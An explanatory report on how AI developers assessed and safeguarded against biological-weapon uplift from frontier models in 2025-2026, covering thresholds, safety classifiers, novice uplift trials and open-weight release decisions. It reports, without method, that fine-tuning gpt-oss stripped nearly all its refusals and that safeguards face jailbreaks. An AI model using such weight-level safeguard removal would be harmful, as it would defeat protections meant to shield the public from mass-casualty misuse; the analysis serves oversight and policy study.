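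Anthropic had built the classifiers for models that passed its CBRN threshold. In February 2025, more than three months before Opus 4, it wrote that it hoped they would reduce the risk from such models. OpenAI used its experience with o3 to improve its monitoring and its procedures for human review, so it could release ChatGPT agent as High capability without first inventing a new system. Its arrangements for legitimate researchers were less developed than its restrictions on everyone else.

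### The safeguards in 2026

By early 2026, Anthropic had made its classifiers run on much less computing power. The first generation had checked answers in isolation, which attackers could exploit. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Persic and colleagues, 2026) described a system that judges each answer in the context of the whole conversation. To save computation, it first screens all traffic with a simple check on Claude's internal activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes text. Only suspicious exchanges go to a more powerful classifier.

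Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the added computation at about 1 per cent, compared with 23.7 per cent for the version in the 2025 paper. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports a refusal rate of 0.05 per cent on ordinary traffic and strong protection in more than 1,700 hours of red teaming. As before, an average over all traffic does not show how often the system refuses biologists.

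In a risk report from early 2026, Anthropic listed Claude Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 as having ASL-3 protections, while the smaller Haiku 4.5 remained at ASL-2. Since Opus 4, the company had required ASL-3 for any model with similar or greater general capabilities, and it reserved its expensive uplift trials for weaker models that might not need such protection. It also gave offline monitoring, which it had called an important backstop in 2025, a lower priority because the results had rarely led to useful action. This made it more dependent on the classifiers and on outsiders who report jailbreaks.

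OpenAI had meanwhile expanded access for approved researchers. According to its *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026), OpenAI introduced GPT-Rosalind, a model for biology and drug development, in April 2026. In May, it announced Rosalind Biodefense, a programme for trusted developers working on biodefence and pandemic preparedness, and by June it had also opened an access route for government partners. OpenAI can narrow or withdraw access, and it bars participants from using the models for dangerous gain-of-function research, which can make pathogens more harmful.

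## Google DeepMind, xAI and open-weight models

Anthropic and OpenAI had many of the same concerns and used some of the same outside testers, so their similar decisions are limited evidence of a general change. Google DeepMind and xAI also had highly capable models in the summer of 2025 but handled the question of biological uplift differently. Developers of open-weight models had fewer precautions available, because they cannot monitor or recall a model once people have downloaded it.

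By 2025, the companies largely agreed that they were looking for "non-expert uplift", meaning help that lets low-skilled people create biological threats with less expertise, money or time. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, described this convergence.

### Google DeepMind's threshold and its early warning

In the February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, a model reaches the first CBRN threshold if it can "significantly assist a low-resourced actor with dual-use scientific protocols" and this help leads to "a substantial increase in ability to cause a mass casualty event". The baseline is an attacker who uses no generative AI.

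Google describes attackers by their resources, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI describe them by their training. A skilled virologist with little money could count as low-resourced but would not be a novice. Google also requires a substantial increase in someone's ability to kill many people, so help with a single step would count only if it had that effect.

Google also set a lower alert threshold to identify models that may reach the main threshold before its next round of tests. As a hypothetical example, if the main threshold were 80 points and models gained about 10 points between rounds, the alert threshold would have to be 70 or lower. When a model reaches the alert threshold, Google assesses it more closely and prepares a response plan, which usually includes safeguards. If a model reaches the main threshold, Google can make it generally available only after an internal body approves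 a safety case, a reasoned argument that the safeguards have reduced the risk enough.

Google kept the kind of safety margin that Anthropic had dropped in 2024. But Google's reports on Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3 do not give a score for the biological alert, so outsiders can't tell how large that margin is.

### Gemini 2.5 Pro and Deep Think

Google concluded in mid-2025 that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached neither the CBRN threshold nor the alert, although the model had already beaten most virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. According to Google's technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), the model gave accurate and detailed answers and provided some "incremental uplift" over what people could find by searching. But it did not "consistently or completely enable progress through key bottleneck stages", and people could get many of the same answers from Gemini 2.0.

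Google based this judgment on multiple-choice tests and on experts' assessments of the model's written answers. An outside team also played attackers who had to produce a feasible plan with the model's help, and found the steps it suggested too broad to be useful. Google predicted that no model it developed before the next round of testing was likely to reach the CBRN threshold.

That prediction soon came into doubt. On 1 August 2025, two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, Google released Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, a version of the model that explores several lines of reasoning at once. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) stated that Deep Think had reached the CBRN alert and that the company could not rule out that it had also reached the main threshold. The company called its approach precautionary, and was the third leading developer to take such a step in about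 ten weeks.

Deep Think's written answers had not changed much. Google found them more detailed and sometimes more accurate, but repeated almost word for word that the model did not consistently or completely get people through the bottlenecks. The new evidence came mainly from a more thorough exercise, in which eight Google experts and seven outside experts worked through specific attack scenarios, then estimated how much the model would raise an attacker's chance of success and how much time it would save. They disagreed about the chance of success without the model but judged that Deep Think gave substantial uplift over web searches in some parts of the process.

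Google published none of the experts' estimates. It added this exercise for Deep Think, so it is unclear how Gemini 2.5 Pro would have done with the same experts and scenarios. Some of the apparent jump in risk may reflect a more thorough test. Outside testers found that Deep Think's answers occasionally contained errors that only an expert would notice, which makes the answers less useful to a beginner.

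The safeguards resembled those at Anthropic and OpenAI. Google blocked dangerous answers, had automated systems and then specialists review conversations for misuse, and could disable accounts. It considered its existing protection of the model's weights sufficient. In its framework, Google recommended only fairly modest security at this threshold, because the low-resourced attackers who would benefit most probably could not steal the weights. This reasoning does not account for a more capable thief who might steal the weights and publish them. Google later recommended a somewhat higher level of security, with added protection against insiders and well-resourced criminals.

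### Gemini 3 Pro and the new wording

Google revised the framework in September 2025. A model now reaches the CBRN threshold if it gives "low to medium resourced actors uplift in reference scenarios" and this results in "additional expected harm at severe scale". The new wording also covers better-funded attackers, which makes the threshold easier to reach. But Google must now estimate the resulting harm, so a model could give a lot of help without reaching the threshold if Google expected little extra harm.

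In November, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) stated that the company's new flagship model had not reached even the alert threshold. It also settled the doubt about Deep Think, stating that "subsequent analysis confirmed" the earlier model had not reached the main threshold, but it did not describe that analysis.

| Model | Wording in force | CBRN alert | CBRN threshold |
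|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | February 2025 | not reached | not reached |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | February 2025 | reached | not ruled out in August, "not met" by November |
| Gemini 3 Pro | September 2025 | not reached | not reached |

Gemini 3 Pro received a lower rating than Deep Think even though it did significantly better on LAB-Bench and about as well on the Virology Capabilities Test. Google explained the lower rating by saying that the revised framework was "more appropriately calibrated to real world harm".

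Other new evidence suggested that Gemini 3 Pro provided limited uplift. Experts who tried to get its help in attack scenarios found minimal uplift compared with using the web, mostly time saved. An outside group reported that the model might save time for technically trained users but was of little use to less trained ones, and sometimes made things worse for them. Google also considered preliminary results from an outside laboratory trial with novices, though it had used an earlier Gemini model.

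Basing a threshold on harm is reasonable, since a test score is only an indirect sign of danger. It also gives Google more discretion than basing it on what a model can do, because Google called its estimates of harm "highly uncertain given the lack of historical and empirical data". Google changed its wording and its methods together, so outsiders cannot tell whether Gemini 3 Pro would have reached the alert under the February rules.

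Google kept the CBRN safeguards on Gemini 3 Pro anyway. It also adopted a rule, much like Anthropic's, of applying safeguards whenever it "cannot rule out" that a model has reached a threshold. In April 2026, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) added a lower tier for models that create a material risk of attacks causing "significant but not severe harm". The tier covers some models that the emphasis on severe harm might have left out.

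### xAI and Grok 4

xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), last updated on 20 August, describes the model's "expert-level biology capabilities" as the area of highest concern. With its safeguards removed, Grok 4 scored well above human experts on two tests of laboratory troubleshooting. The table gives results for the version that developers use through xAI's programming interface and for the consumer version.

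| Test | Human experts | Grok 4, developers' version | Grok 4, consumer version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test, text questions only | 22.1 per cent | 60 per cent | 71 per cent |
| BioLP-bench | 38.4 per cent | 47 per cent | 44 per cent |
| WMDP, biology | not given | 87 per cent | 88 per cent |

The virology comparison is inexact because xAI tested Grok 4 only on the questions without images, which are fewer than a third of the total, while the experts' average comes from the full test. The questions with images may be harder for a model, so the scores also do not show that Grok 4 was better than OpenAI's o3, which had answered both kinds of question.

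xAI responded by adding filters to all its products that block detailed help with critical steps towards biological weapons, and similar filters for chemical weapons. It also instructed the model to refuse requests that showed a clear intent to do serious harm. On xAI's own set of harmful requests, Grok 4 answered at most 1 per cent, even when testers added jailbreaks. But those requests covered many kinds of crime, and xAI gave no separate figure for biology and no measure of how often its filters failed or blocked legitimate work. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025), from September, repeats the emphasis on refusing requests about CBRN weapons.

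The Grok 4 card does not place the model above or below a capability threshold. xAI reported high scores, wrote that a high score does not necessarily mean a higher risk, and concluded that Grok 4 with its safeguards presented a low risk of malicious use. The card describes no trial with novices and no red teaming by biologists. But xAI was less guarded than Anthropic or OpenAI about the general danger. It cited Brent and McKelvey and stated as fact that leading models "significantly lower the barrier to entry" for creating biological weapons.

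xAI added protections like those of its competitors without saying what test result would have required them or would allow it to remove them. This makes it hard to tell from the decision whether the evidence had changed. xAI may have been as worried as the others, or it may have added the filters because they took little effort, whatever the risk.

### Who reported their tests

In June 2025, Ho and Berg compared what eight AI companies had published about biological risk. Anthropic had reported ten evaluations for Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI four for o3 and o4-mini. Google's account of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Meta's of Llama 4 were even less comprehensive. As far as Ho and Berg knew, xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek had not said whether they had tested for biological risk.

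xAI's August card ended its silence two months later. The finding about Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek describes only the position in mid-2025. Outsiders did learn something about two of these companies' models that August, when OpenAI ran its biology tests on DeepSeek R1 and Alibaba's Qwen 3. But a competitor's test scores are not a judgment by the developer about whether its model is safe to release.

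Companies that do publish reports sometimes publish them after releasing the model. Fortune (2025) reported that Google had not published a model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro by 9 April 2025, although people were already using the model. Google said it had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". OpenAI had likewise released deep research weeks before publishing its system card.

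Uneven reporting gives a misleading picture of which models are dangerous. A company that runs ten tests is more likely to find something worrying than one that runs none, even if their models are equally capable. Ho and Berg gave the example of o4-mini, which they considered broadly as capable as Opus 4, but nobody knew how it would do in Anthropic's planning trial. Companies may also have an incentive to test too little, since a worrying result brings extra work and restrictions. In July 2026, *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, by Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, found that evaluations still differed and that developers still needed methods for judging whether a model helps non-experts materially more than public tools do.

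### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

When a company runs a model on its own computers, it can release the model with filters and improve them later. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can leave out the filters and retrain the model to remove the protections in its weights. The developer therefore has to decide before release whether the model would be safe after someone removes its safeguards.

OpenAI faced this decision in August 2025 with gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight models. Before releasing them, it fine-tuned the larger one to comply with harmful requests and to perform as well as possible in biology. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the test. It assumes an attacker who has technical skill, a strong training set-up and millions of dollars for computing, and who could improve an existing model but not build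 one like it from scratch.

On OpenAI's biology tests, the fine-tuned model scored lower than o3 on all but one, where it was one point ahead. It answered long written questions well but was worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. On four tests from SecureBio, its average performance was about the same as o3's. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even this version did not reach High capability.

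OpenAI also asked whether the release would make open-weight models in general more dangerous. According to its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), another open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss on most of the biology tests. On SecureBio's tests, the fine-tuned gpt-oss scored about 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1 with web browsing. It also did significantly better than other open models on OpenAI's new laboratory troubleshooting test. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological capability that was freely available.

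OpenAI had not fine-tuned the competing models, so it probably underestimated what an attacker could already do with them. If so, gpt-oss added even less than the scores suggest. SecureBio's comparison left out two of the strongest open models, which came out after its analysis was complete.

The test also gave discouraging results about protections built into the model's weights. OpenAI could remove nearly all the model's refusals without making it less capable. It had also filtered hazardous biology out of the training data and roughly halved some other biological material, but gpt-oss did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, which was trained without the same reduction. Wallace and colleagues concluded that cutting the biological data had no substantial effect.

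### What "below High" meant for open weights

OpenAI's decision on gpt-oss is hard to reconcile with its decision on GPT-5 the same month. Both GPT-5 and the fine-tuned gpt-oss performed similarly to o3 on SecureBio's tests. Yet OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High, while it released the weights of gpt-oss after judging that the model had not reached High.

OpenAI already had the safeguards that GPT-5 needed. Treating gpt-oss as High would probably have meant not publishing it, since OpenAI's framework requires safeguards that nobody can enforce on a downloaded model. Precaution was therefore harder for gpt-oss than for GPT-5, although OpenAI could correct only GPT-5 after release.

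OpenAI could answer that the fine-tuned model was a worst case. Wallace and colleagues noted that a novice probably lacked the expertise to assemble some of its training data. The fine-tuned model also did worse than o3 on most of OpenAI's own tests. These are good reasons to think the typical download was less dangerous than the tested version. But a novice would not need to do the fine-tuning if somebody more skilled shared the result, and Wallace and colleagues pointed out that people had already published "uncensored" versions of many open models.

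Meta had justified releasing Llama 3 in 2024 more simply, by saying that its planning trial had found no significant uplift. Wallace and colleagues criticised recent open-weight releases, including Llama 3, for estimating harm by how often the released model refused unsafe requests, even though an attacker could retrain it. This is not entirely fair to Meta, which had also run the planning trial. But Meta did not report fine-tuning Llama 3 for biology, so OpenAI tested its own model more strictly, although its test involved no novices and did not measure uplift.

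### Whether one company's safeguards matter

An obvious objection to all the safeguards of 2025 is that an attacker can avoid them by using a comparable open model. The benefit of safeguards on a closed model can be written as

max(*U*, *O*) − max(*G*, *O*)

where *U* is the help an attacker would get from the closed model without safeguards, *G* is the help available despite the safeguards, and *O* is the help from the best open model. The formula assumes that attackers always choose the most helpful option. If, with invented figures, *U* is 30 points, *G* is 5 and *O* is 10, the safeguards take away 20 points of help. If *O* rises to 28, they take away only 2, however well they work.

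OpenAI's results suggest that the gap was small in the summer of 2025. On SecureBio's tests, DeepSeek R1 with browsing scored only a few points below o3, released that April. These scores don't measure how much a model would help an attacker, but they lend the objection some support.

In its February 2025 framework, Google DeepMind wrote that its measures would reduce the risk to society only "if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection", and that whether it adopted them might depend on what others did. In the accompanying announcement, Google DeepMind (2025) called the security of advanced models a "collective-action problem".

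By April 2026, Google's decision rule took other companies' models into account. If a rival's model is equally capable and has few safeguards, Google DeepMind may conclude that its own release adds little risk. It may also publish the weights of a model that has reached the threshold if it judges that the benefits outweigh the risks.

One reply is that closed models are often more capable than open ones, and safeguards restrict access to the capabilities that open models lack. Safeguards matter most when a new model can do something that no open model can, which is also when the least is known about its dangers. Some attackers will also use the chatbot they already know rather than the best tool available. Running a large open model takes equipment and some skill, though other companies may offer it as a ready-made service.

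A more basic reply is that if every developer asks only whether its model adds much to those already available, each release can pass while the total risk keeps growing. Anthropic excluded other companies' language models from its baseline in 2023 for this reason. OpenAI partly avoided the problem with gpt-oss by asking both whether the model was High in absolute terms and whether it advanced what open models could do. The first question sets a limit that doesn't change when a competitor releases a more dangerous model. But that limit depends on correctly judging whether a model is below High, and the developer of an open model can't correct a mistaken judgment after release.

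## Later trials of planning and laboratory work

When Anthropic and OpenAI strengthened their protections in 2025, neither had good evidence of how much a language model helps a novice in a laboratory. Anthropic had only its eight-person pilot from 2024. A much larger trial began three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, but its results did not come out until February 2026. Meanwhile, Anthropic and other researchers measured how much models help people with biology tasks done on paper or on a computer.

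People with a model did much better on most written and computer-based tasks. In the laboratory, novices with a model were no more likely to complete the main series of tasks than novices with only the internet.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Shen Zhou Hong and colleagues at Active Site, a research organisation in Massachusetts, described the trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. None of the 153 participants had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Four-fifths were undergraduates. Half had backgrounds in biological subjects, about a third in other technical subjects, and the rest in the humanities or other fields. Most had about as much training as the novices described in the companies' thresholds, or slightly less.

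Hong and colleagues randomly assigned 76 people to use only the internet and 77 to use language models as well. The second group could choose among the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, with safety classifiers switched off. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 became available in August. The trial therefore covered most of the models the companies were assessing at the time, but not ChatGPT agent.

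Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They worked alone on five tasks: measuring small volumes of liquid, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. Together, these tasks resemble reverse genetics, in which scientists make a virus from its known genetic sequence. The core sequence of tasks was growing the cells, assembling the DNA and producing the virus.

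Staff gave participants safety training and told them the goal of each task, but provided no protocols. Participants had to find a method themselves and choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. They could make as many attempts as they liked. The assessors did not know which group had produced each sample.

The Frontier Model Forum and Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that works to prevent pandemics, funded the trial. In September 2025, Anthropic wrote that it was co-sponsoring a larger laboratory study with Sentinel Bio through the Forum, which was evidently this trial. So AI companies helped pay for a test of their own products. But Hong and colleagues registered the design in advance, and the funders could advise on it without controlling it.

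Four of the 77 people with models (5.2 per cent) completed the core sequence, as did five of the 76 without them (6.6 per cent). Chance could easily produce such a small difference, and with two more successes the model group would have had the higher rate.

The models may still have helped with parts of the work. In the model group, 68.8 per cent succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3 per cent of the internet group, and the model group succeeded about six days sooner. The difference in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.059). It was larger, and significant, among the 128 people who attended nearly every session. But Hong and colleagues tested several tasks in two sets of participants, so one significant result is weak evidence on its own.

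They also divided the last four tasks into 22 steps and counted how many people completed each. The model group was ahead at 21 of them, but the counts are not independent, because anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones. This makes the lead weaker evidence than 21 separate results would be. An analysis that accounted for the order of the steps estimated an 81 to 96 per cent probability, depending on the task, that models helped people get further.

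### Why so few people finished

Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8 per cent without models and 40.4 per cent with them. In a companion study, subject experts and forecasters with strong records predicted 12 and 27 per cent. In both pairs, the rate with models was more than double the rate without them, and all four figures were far too high.

Growing cells was easier than expected, but assembling DNA and producing the virus were much harder than expert advice and pilot testing had suggested. Participants had to grow cells successfully before they could try to produce the virus, and staff released the tasks at different times, so a slow start left less time for the hardest work.

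The models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells but were least reliable on the DNA task, where people most needed help. That task required them to analyse sequences and recommend particular fragments and reagents, and they often got these wrong. People with models requested materials sooner than the internet group but were no more likely to request the right ones.

With so few successes, the trial could reliably detect only a very large effect. Hong and colleagues calculated that it had about a 36 per cent chance of detecting an effect if models doubled the odds of completing the core sequence, which would have raised the completion rate from 6.6 to about 12 per cent (author's arithmetic). If models tripled the odds, the chance was 73 per cent.

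### What the estimated uplift allows

Hong and colleagues analysed all five tasks together to get more information from the data. Their statistical model assumed that the effects on different tasks were related and that some participants were more skilled than others, so results from tasks with many successes could inform the estimates for tasks with few. Because they added this analysis after seeing how low completion rates were, it is weaker evidence than a test planned beforehand.

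The analysis estimated that access to language models multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.74 to 2.62. If, for illustration, 20 per cent of novices succeeded with only the internet, about 28 per cent would be expected to succeed with models. The interval would run from 15 per cent, slightly worse than without models, to 52 per cent, more than double the original rate. The estimated probability that models provide some benefit was 85.5 per cent.

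Hong and colleagues saw no sign that uplift accumulated across the three core tasks. Their estimate for the three together was 1.32 times, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35. If the tasks were independent, an uplift of 1.42 times on each would multiply the chance of completing all three by about 2.9 (author's arithmetic).

These results bear on Anthropic's decision about Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's threat analysis had treated an uplift of up to 2.8 times in a real-world trial as acceptable. Both intervals lie below that figure, so on this measure the models of mid-2025 had probably not reached the level that worried Anthropic. But 2.62 is close to 2.8, and Anthropic's rule required the company to show that a model was clearly below the threshold. The laboratory result would have strengthened the case for keeping Opus 4 at ASL-2, but would not have settled it.

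The comparison is also rough. Anthropic measured uplift against the online resources of 2023, while the control group could use the internet of 2025. Participants worked in a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials or join the tasks into one continuous project. Hong and colleagues warned that their results might not be a suitable estimate of the worst case.

### Smaller laboratory studies

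Hong and colleagues found few earlier studies of hands-on laboratory work, and those were very small, short or both. In one from 2025, Romero-Severson and colleagues asked about ten novices to make bacteria produce a precursor of insulin. Novices with a language model did not do significantly better than those without one, though they showed some signs of a benefit.

The larger trial partly supports Anthropic's inference from its pilot that tacit knowledge might be less of a barrier than many people thought. Growing cells requires sterile technique and the ability to judge by eye whether cells are healthy. People usually learn these skills from a mentor, but more than half of the internet group grew cells without one. Novices did much worse at DNA assembly and virus production, so the pilot's simple protocols were a poor guide to harder work.

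In December 2025, OpenAI published laboratory work in which a model improved an existing procedure for copying DNA. This is evidence that a model can contribute useful ideas to biology, but OpenAI did not compare novices with and without a model.

### Novices working on a computer

Language models made a much larger difference in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, by Zhang, Knight and colleagues, most of them at the data company Scale AI or SecureBio. Ten people from non-scientific backgrounds answered written questions over two months, alternating between tasks with and without models. Another 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, worked on longer computing tasks, mostly one each. Participants had up to 13 hours for the most involved tasks. Those with models could use several, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from halfway through the study, Claude Opus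 4.

Overall, models raised novices' accuracy from about 5 per cent to more than 17 per cent. Zhang and colleagues described this as making them 4.16 times more accurate, with a 95 per cent interval of 2.63 to 6.87. But that interval is for an odds ratio, and the percentages imply that accuracy rose by a factor of roughly three and a half.

On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1 per cent without models and 27.7 per cent with them, while expert virologists averaged 22.2 per cent. Novices with models also beat the experts on two of the other three tests for which Zhang and colleagues had expert scores. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and might have done better with more time.

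The main exception was a long virology design task, on which people scored 53.4 per cent with models and 58.2 per cent without. Zhang and colleagues had given everyone the key scientific paper, and thought this had removed much of the models' advantage because nobody had to search for it. Some models also refused to help, and the researchers had accidentally left out part of the instructions. The result is hard to interpret, but it fits the idea that models help less once people have the right source.

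The study has other weaknesses. The same ten people answered all the written questions, and some participants had experience of testing language models, which a typical novice would lack. Zhang and colleagues also concluded that safeguards hardly hindered anyone, because 89.6 per cent of participants with models did not mention difficulty getting past them. Some of these participants may have had difficulty without mentioning it, which weakens this evidence.

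### Experts planning how to make a virus

Anthropic's later planning trials used more skilled participants. For Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, Anthropic asked people with doctoral-level expertise to write a complete laboratory protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus. They did no laboratory work. Deloitte designed the trial and its scoring rubric. Anthropic ran the trial to help decide whether the model needed ASL-4 protections, so it does not show how much Opus 4.5 would help a novice.

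| Model | Average score with the model | Average score without it (author's arithmetic) | Uplift | Average critical failures, out of 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.403 | 0.31 | 1.32 times | 9.57 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.498 | 0.27 | 1.82 times | 8.36 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.668 | 0.34 | 1.97 times | 5.8 |

Participants in the Opus 4.5 trial had four days, twice as long as in the Opus 4 trial, which probably explains why the control group also scored higher. Because the control score was higher, the uplift ratio rose only slightly, but the difference in points grew by nearly half, from 0.22 to 0.33 (author's arithmetic). The extra time may have helped participants with a model more than those without one, so it is unclear how much of this growth came from a better model.

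Before the trial, Anthropic had registered two results that it would treat as an important signal: an uplift of more than 2 times, or an average of fewer than 4.5 critical failures with the model. Opus 4.5 fell just short of the first threshold and missed the second by a wider margin. Anthropic called both thresholds highly conservative, since even one critical failure would probably make a protocol unworkable.

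Anthropic also ran virology protocol trials for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, and Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that it offered only to selected partners later that year. According to *Section 2*, an outside summary of Anthropic's results, participants averaged 6.6 critical failures with Opus 4.6 and 4.3 with Mythos Preview. A second summary, *Claude Mythos Preview*, gives averages of 6.5 for Opus 4.6 and 11.6 for people with only the internet. The small discrepancy doesn't change how the two models compare, but second-hand figures deserve less confidence than Anthropic's own.

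Failures declined overall from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Mythos Preview, but people made more of them with Opus 4.6 than with Opus 4.5. The groups contained different people, so chance or a difference in skill could explain an increase of this size. Those explanations are less plausible for the overall decline.

If Anthropic scored all the trials in the same way, Mythos Preview also crossed the line of 4.5 failures that the company had registered for Opus 4.5. In November, Anthropic had used the trial to assess the higher threshold, but by the time of Mythos Preview it was using the trial as evidence about known biological weapons. It had warned in November that it might revise the lines as it learned more. The change makes sense because the virus, though difficult to make, was already described in published work. But it meant that a result Anthropic had planned to treat as a warning about ASL-4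 no longer counted as one.

Anthropic used a different trial to study novel weapons. It asked people with doctorates in biology to construct scenarios for a catastrophic attack using Mythos Preview. None of them produced a plan without critical shortcomings, and neither did the model working alone. Specialists could consistently construct largely feasible scenarios, so the task was possible.

### Why the paper and laboratory results differ

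| Work | Participants | Measure | Without a model | With a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer-based biology | Novices | Average accuracy | about 5 per cent | over 17 per cent |
| Virus protocol on paper (Opus 4.5) | Experts | Average score | 34 per cent | 67 per cent |
| Growing cells in a laboratory | Novices | Share who succeeded | 55.3 per cent | 68.8 per cent |
| Core sequence in a laboratory | Novices | Share who completed it | 6.6 per cent | 5.2 per cent |

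Part of the contrast comes from scoring. A written plan can earn most of the points and still contain an error that would ruin it, whereas Hong and colleagues counted the core sequence as complete only if a participant succeeded at all three tasks. The results differ less when both kinds of work are scored the same way. In the laboratory, people with models were slightly ahead at most steps, and planners with models usually still made critical errors. In both settings, models seem to have helped people get further without making them likely to succeed.

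This cannot explain everything, since models raised novices' scores on the computer-based tasks far more than their success at any laboratory task. One possible reason is that novices lacked hands-on skill. Participants in both laboratory groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, which suggests that a demonstration can teach things that text cannot. But people did much worse at assembling DNA than at growing cells, which should have been one of the hardest tasks if manual skill were the main obstacle. At least part of the problem with assembling DNA was that the models chose the wrong sequences and materials.

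The laboratory trial may also have been too short. Its 39 sessions came to 156 hours, or about four weeks of full-time work, while Anthropic's threshold assumes an attacker with up to a year. Hong and colleagues thought that people who had reached later steps might be more likely to finish eventually. The model group's lead at the intermediate steps somewhat supports this. But extra time would have helped the internet group too, and models did not significantly speed up any task except growing cells.

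Newer models might do better in the laboratory. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 76 per cent on the LAB-Bench questions about assembling DNA, above the human level, and Hong and colleagues pointed to newer biology tools that make fewer errors in analysing sequences. These are improvements in work at which the 2025 models failed, but they don't show that novices would now succeed, because the 2025 models also scored high on written tests. The models' age also cannot explain why novices in 2025 gained so much on a computer and so little in a laboratory, because the two studies used many of the same models.

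Users may also get less help from a model than it can give. In the computer-based study, models alone often outscored novices who used them. On SecureBio's molecular biology test, the best model scored 49.2 per cent alone, while novices with models scored 25.3 per cent. Zhang and colleagues found that people who deferred more to the models tended to do better. In the laboratory, 40 per cent of the model group never uploaded a picture, although a picture may be the easiest way for a beginner to describe a problem.

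Some evidence counts against this explanation. All the laboratory participants had four hours of training in using language models, and those who used them more did not do significantly better at growing cells. Deferring to a model also helps only when the model is right, so it would not have solved the problems with DNA assembly. A more plausible version is that novices couldn't tell which answers to trust. The laboratory participants' opinions fit this. Between the second and eighth weeks, participants with access to models came to think the models had helped them less, while those without access became more confident that models would have helped.

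No single explanation accounts for all the results. The models' mistakes in the DNA task are the best-documented obstacle, because Hong and colleagues could see them in the participants' conversations. The effects of a longer trial or more skilful use are still untested.

### What Anthropic concluded in 2026

In 2026, Anthropic replaced its CBRN thresholds with CB-1 and CB-2. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds obtain and use known chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. CB-1 is close to the old CBRN-3 threshold but leaves out radiological and nuclear weapons. CB-2 covers help with novel weapons that could cause far more damage than past catastrophes such as COVID-19.

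Anthropic wrote that it was hard to be confident whether Mythos Preview had reached CB-1, but gave the model the corresponding protections. Much of its evidence came from more than a dozen experts, who rated the model's help from 0 to 4. A rating of 2 meant the model saved an expert meaningful time, and Anthropic treated a median of 2 as a meaningful signal of CB-1 capabilities. The median was 2, and two biology experts gave a 3.

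These ratings are indirect evidence of whether a model has reached CB-1, because that threshold concerns novices. Anthropic reasoned that a model must be able to give the kind of guidance a typical expert could before it can reach CB-1. Even if so, a novice might be unable to use that guidance, as the laboratory trial suggests. The ratings are therefore a better reason to treat CB-1 as reached, as a precaution, than to conclude that the model had reached it.

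For CB-2, Anthropic looked for at least a third of the experts to give Mythos Preview a rating of 4, meaning rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert. No expert gave that rating. The experts found that the model was good at summarising and combining published research but was overconfident, tended to make experiments needlessly complicated, and was poor at separating promising ideas from implausible ones. Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached CB-2.

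Anthropic conceded that on a very literal reading of its policy, Mythos Preview and many other models already gave "significant help" to the people CB-2 was meant to cover, simply by making them more productive. It planned to revise the wording to match its intent. By July, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, a model reached CB-2 only if it could "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that novel weapons require. A model that greatly speeds up a team of experts can fall short of CB-2 if the team still needs a world-leading specialist.

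The clarification was reasonable, because Anthropic would learn little from a threshold that any useful research assistant crosses. But it also made the written definition of CB-2 harder to meet just as the judgments were becoming less certain. In June, Anthropic had decided that Claude Mythos 5 did not cross CB-2 but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It thought that the model without safeguards could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", which is close to the wording it had found too broad. Anthropic explained in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* that it had launched another of its models, Claude Fable 5, with almost all biology queries blocked because of such concerns.

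Anthropic ran no trials with people for Opus 5, since it judged the model less capable overall than Mythos 5. It relied partly on an experiment in which each model had 24 hours and $10,000 to design 30 proteins. Mythos 5 delivered all 30. One attempt with an early version of Opus 5 produced 17 unranked designs, and another produced none, because the model spent hours checking its own work. Anthropic ran only a few such experiments, but they revealed a weakness that its standard tests missed. On those tests, Opus 5 did about as well as Mythos 5.

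Anthropic again treated CB-1 as reached because Opus 5 was more capable than earlier models it had placed there as a precaution. In September, Anthropic said more directly that it judged Claude Mythos 5.1 to have CB-1 capabilities. It still placed the model below CB-2, "with some uncertainty". In *Claude Mythos 5.2*, which announced a later version, Anthropic also described the biology abilities of such models as a potential source of misuse.

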